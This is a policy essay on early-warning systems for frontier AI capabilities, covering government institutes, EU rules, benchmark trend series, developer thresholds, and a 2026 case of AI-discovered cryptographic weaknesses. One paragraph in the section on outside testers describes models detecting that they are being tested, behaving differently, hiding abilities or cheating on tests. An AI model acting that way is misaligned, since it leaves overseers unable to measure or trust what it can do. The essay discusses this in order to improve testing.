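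The AI Security Institute shared its results mainly with the government and AI companies until December 2025, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It now publishes many of them, and it can get warnings to the prime minister quickly. In a letter dated 29 November 2026, it told Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them, but added that it remained "highly uncertain", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The next day Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

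Few foresight programs have reached policymakers so directly. However, the sentence Burnham read to Parliament gave no date, probability or measure, so a reviewer in 2030 could not score its accuracy. The institute would have given him a better warning, and left a better record, by adding its estimate of how likely this was to happen by the end of 2027.

### Alerts, indicators and trend series

The European Union's AI Act allows for warnings that do not fit a predefined list. A scientific panel of independent experts can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The panel must give its reasons, and the Commission can then demand information from the developer or evaluate the model itself.

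This arrangement avoids long intervals, because the panel can act at any time. It also handles follow-up better than most foresight projects did, since each alert goes to an office with legal powers. The panel is weaker on evidence, because its members can't judge a model they know nothing about. If an alert needs broad support among them, a correct minority view could also be lost, as it is in a Delphi median.

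The Act also requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of using more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model, or of learning that it will use that many. The Commission can therefore learn about a model before anyone has tested it. But the amount of computing is only a rough guide to ability, and a developer that finds a better training method could produce a jump in ability without using more computing.

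The OECD's AI capability indicators, first published in 2025, cover much more than security. Experts rate AI on nine human abilities, including language, creativity, social interaction and the handling of objects, with five described levels for each. Ministries can use the ratings to compare AI with the skills that jobs or schools require. But the indicators are too coarse for early warning. The first edition put the best language models at level three, and a model could improve a great deal before experts moved it to level four. Expert panels also need time to update the ratings.

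Independent groups publish new measurements much faster. METR's time horizon is a single defined quantity, so anyone can see when a new model departs from the trend. However, it covers mostly software, and METR needs ever longer tasks as models improve. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one index so that it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. In December 2025 it reported that the rate of progress on this index had nearly doubled around April 2024. Although the change was large, establishing it took about 20 months of further data.

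An index can also hide a jump in one ability. In a simple average of 40 tests, a model whose score on one test rose from 20 to 80 would gain only 1.5 points overall. Epoch's method is more elaborate, but any combined score has this problem. The remedy is to publish the separate results as well, which Epoch does.

| Instrument | What it measures | How often | Who is told first |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Performance on security-related tasks; strength of safeguards | As important models appear | Government and developers |
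| EU scientific panel | Signs of serious risk from a general-purpose model | Whenever members see cause | The Commission's AI Office |
| OECD indicators | Nine human abilities, on five levels | Occasionally | The public |
| METR | Length of software tasks completed | After many major releases | Usually the public |
| Epoch AI | Scores on many benchmarks, separate and combined | After most major releases | The public |
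| Developers' thresholds | Dangerous abilities that each company has defined | Usually before release | The company's own staff |

### Developers' capability thresholds

The largest developers have set written capability thresholds at which they will add safeguards or limit access. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the "critical" threshold in cyber security. It planned to release the model widely but at first give only trusted testers access to its most powerful cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

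Such a threshold connects a measurement to a response, which national foresight programs seldom did. It also comes from the people with the earliest access to a model. But the definitions leave room for judgment. OpenAI's 2025 framework described critical cyber ability partly as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many" well-defended real systems without human help, and testers could reasonably disagree about how many that is. The company also chooses the threshold, runs the test and decides what to announce. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, so each announcement could affect the share price.

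The US government has tried to make this self-monitoring more reliable. On 29 September six American companies signed a voluntary White House Accord on AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*). They promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do, and independent audits, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

In December they added deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has agreed to form an internal monitoring team and hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for its safety controls by the end of January 2027. They set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. An auditor who reports a year after a capability jump may improve the next company's procedures, but will be too late to warn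 anyone about that jump.

### What outside testers cannot see

Independent groups mostly test models that companies have released or offered to them. The strongest models are often still inside the companies, where staff use them for research. A public trend series can therefore lag behind what AI can do, even when it is up to date. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

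The British institute has tested some models before release, but it relies on companies to cooperate. In October it was proposing technical standards, not seeking to impose requirements on developers. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes its position as delicate while calls for regulation grow. The institute might lose access to models if it pressed companies too hard, but it could miss the most important ones if it accepted whatever access it got.

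AI models also pose a problem that drugs and batteries do not, because some can detect signs that they are being tested and may then behave differently than in ordinary use. A low score may therefore mean either that the model lacks an ability or that it did not show it. A high score is usually better evidence, because a model cannot display an ability it doesn't have, although it may cheat on the test. So this problem is more likely to make testers miss a jump than raise a false alarm. Testers can reduce the problem, but not eliminate it, by making tests more like real work, reading the record of how the model reached its answers, and comparing test results with what the model does in use.

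### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In the joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI explained that they had made the discoveries "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithms and withheld the dates. The known order of events is as follows:

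| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed | The two companies find the weaknesses | Their researchers |
| "Promptly" afterwards | They report them | US officials |
| 2 December | US agencies announce that companies have disclosed discoveries | The public, in outline |
| 5 December | The companies confirm the findings | The public, without technical details |

The first notice came from the companies' own tests, before release, when a government can make the most use of it. The subjects of those tests were listed in advance, but the results were left open. Staff knew they wanted to examine cryptography but did not need to know which weakness a model might find.

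The British institute's cyber tests would have been less likely to find the mathematical weakness, even with the same models. The institute grades many of its tasks automatically, which requires a known answer, and estimates how long an expert would take to complete them. Nobody can do either for a weakness that no expert has discovered. METR's and Epoch's series could have shown that models were improving quickly at related work, but neither group measures attacks on cryptography. The EU panel could have sent an alert if someone had told its members, but the companies' statement mentions reports only to the US government.

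The one good public sign came on 28 July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature system, and a new way to attack a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected systems in use. But an official could have asked that day what else such a model might break, four months before the December warning. The EU panel could have asked the same question.

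The warning caused confusion. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which should resist quantum computers. The same day, the NSA and two other agencies stated that the recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that the NSA's detailed guidance was aimed mainly at classified and military systems and their contractors. The two messages were compatible, since military networks may need to switch more urgently than a bank's customers.

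Many readers saw the encryption warnings as contradictory. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even security experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was. Cryptocurrencies plunged and security companies' shares soared. Rumours had also spread that AI was close to solving P versus NP. On 30 November, Anthropic had announced a separate, theoretical attack on post-quantum standards, which outside cryptographers considered impractical. Edoardo Persichetti, a researcher in the field, told Paoletto (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*) that he was surprised to see such a warning from the NSA. Other experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

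Officials had to withhold the technical details, since publishing them could have helped attackers. But they could have issued a single notice with separate deadlines for military networks and everyone else. Because the discovery dates are also secret, outsiders cannot calculate how much time the reports gained or compare the two companies' speed. The companies could give those dates to an auditor now and publish them once the weak algorithms are out of use.

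### Design options and their costs

More frequent measurement is the easiest improvement to justify. At the institute's February rate, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete grows about sixfold in a year, but only 1.6-fold in three months. Testers would need more staff, more computing power and a steady supply of new tasks, because models soon master the old ones. More frequent testing would also produce more false alarms, which are already the main burden of horizon scanning. If testers checked 50 abilities every quarter and each check had a 5 percent chance of wrongly showing a jump, they would average ten false alarms a year. Before telling ministers about a surprising result, they could spend a few days repeating the test with a different team.

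Scored forecasts would add very little to the cost. Before testing a new model, each team member could write down the score they expected and how likely the model was to cross each threshold within the next year. Comparing these forecasts with the results would show how surprising the model was, and after several models the government would know whether its testers were usually too cautious. Public forecasts about dangerous abilities could help attackers or move share prices, so officials might keep some of them confidential until the forecast deadline had passed.

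Keeping these forecasts separate also preserves the minority views that a median would hide, and a minister who read the dissenters' reasons might order another test. But a minister could also pick whichever forecast suits a decision already made. Publishing the dissenters' past scores would discourage this and show whether they usually deserved attention.

None of this finds an ability that nobody thought to measure, so governments also need people to explore new models without a fixed list of tests. Fifty specialists from different fields, each paid €1,000 a day for ten days, would cost €500,000 per model, plus computing. That is a modest sum for a national government, but much of the work would turn up nothing important. The specialists would also need access to unreleased models, and each extra person with access makes a leak more likely. Testers should record what the specialists found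 and dismissed, so that a reviewer can later tell whether a missed ability had been visible.

Agreeing on responses beforehand matters because warnings are useful only for a limited time. In tests published in July 2026, the AI Security Institute found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for models released in most of 2025. Once an ability is freely available, a company can no longer control who uses it. A government that spent three months deciding how to respond to a new closed model would use up 43 to 75 percent of the time before open-weight models caught up.

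A prior agreement could specify, for example, that if two teams confirm that a model can break into well-defended hospital systems, hospitals receive emergency funding within two weeks. However, officials might commit themselves to the wrong response, or a company might avoid running a test because the result would trigger burdensome obligations. Letting ministers depart from the plan, provided they publish their reasons, would reduce the first risk. Requiring the test on a fixed schedule would deal with the second.

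### The case for resilience

Someone who has read the record of technology foresight might reasonably give up on prediction and spend the money on resilience, building systems that can withstand or recover from many kinds of shock. A hospital with good backups can recover from a cyberattack without having forecast whether a teenager, a foreign army or an AI model would carry it out first.

Recent official advice tends to emphasise preparation. In June 2026, intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI-enabled attacks were months away, not years, and told company boards to ensure their defences work under pressure (NTD, *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*). In August, more than 100 companies called for stronger defences in an open letter (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic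 issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). After the NSA's warning, Otto (2026) argued in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that readiness depends on being able to replace any algorithm quickly rather than on trusting a particular one.

The cryptography case only partly supports the argument. Governments had been preparing for quantum computers, but the discoveries came from AI. As with ISDN and the Internet, experts had foreseen the function but expected a different technology to perform it. Their preparation still helped, because the new standards rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses that AI found. In July the cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), had already remarked that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, since the world was changing its algorithms anyway.

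But that resilience began with a prediction in 1994, when the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer, which nobody could then build, would break the public-key methods in common use. Cryptographers took this possibility seriously enough to spend years designing replacements. Otherwise, there might have been no tested standards to move to in 2026. It was also partly luck that the same replacements protected against both threats, and Anthropic's theoretical attack on the new standards is a reason not to count on such luck again.

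Governments also cannot make everything resilient at once, so they need some idea of what to protect first and how fast. An order that President Trump signed in June had already sped up the American move to post-quantum cryptography. After their discoveries, Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own migration forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. The specific warning sped up a migration that general resilience work had already made possible. Even a short delay can expose secrets that must be kept for decades, because an attacker can copy encrypted files today and read them once the encryption can be broken.
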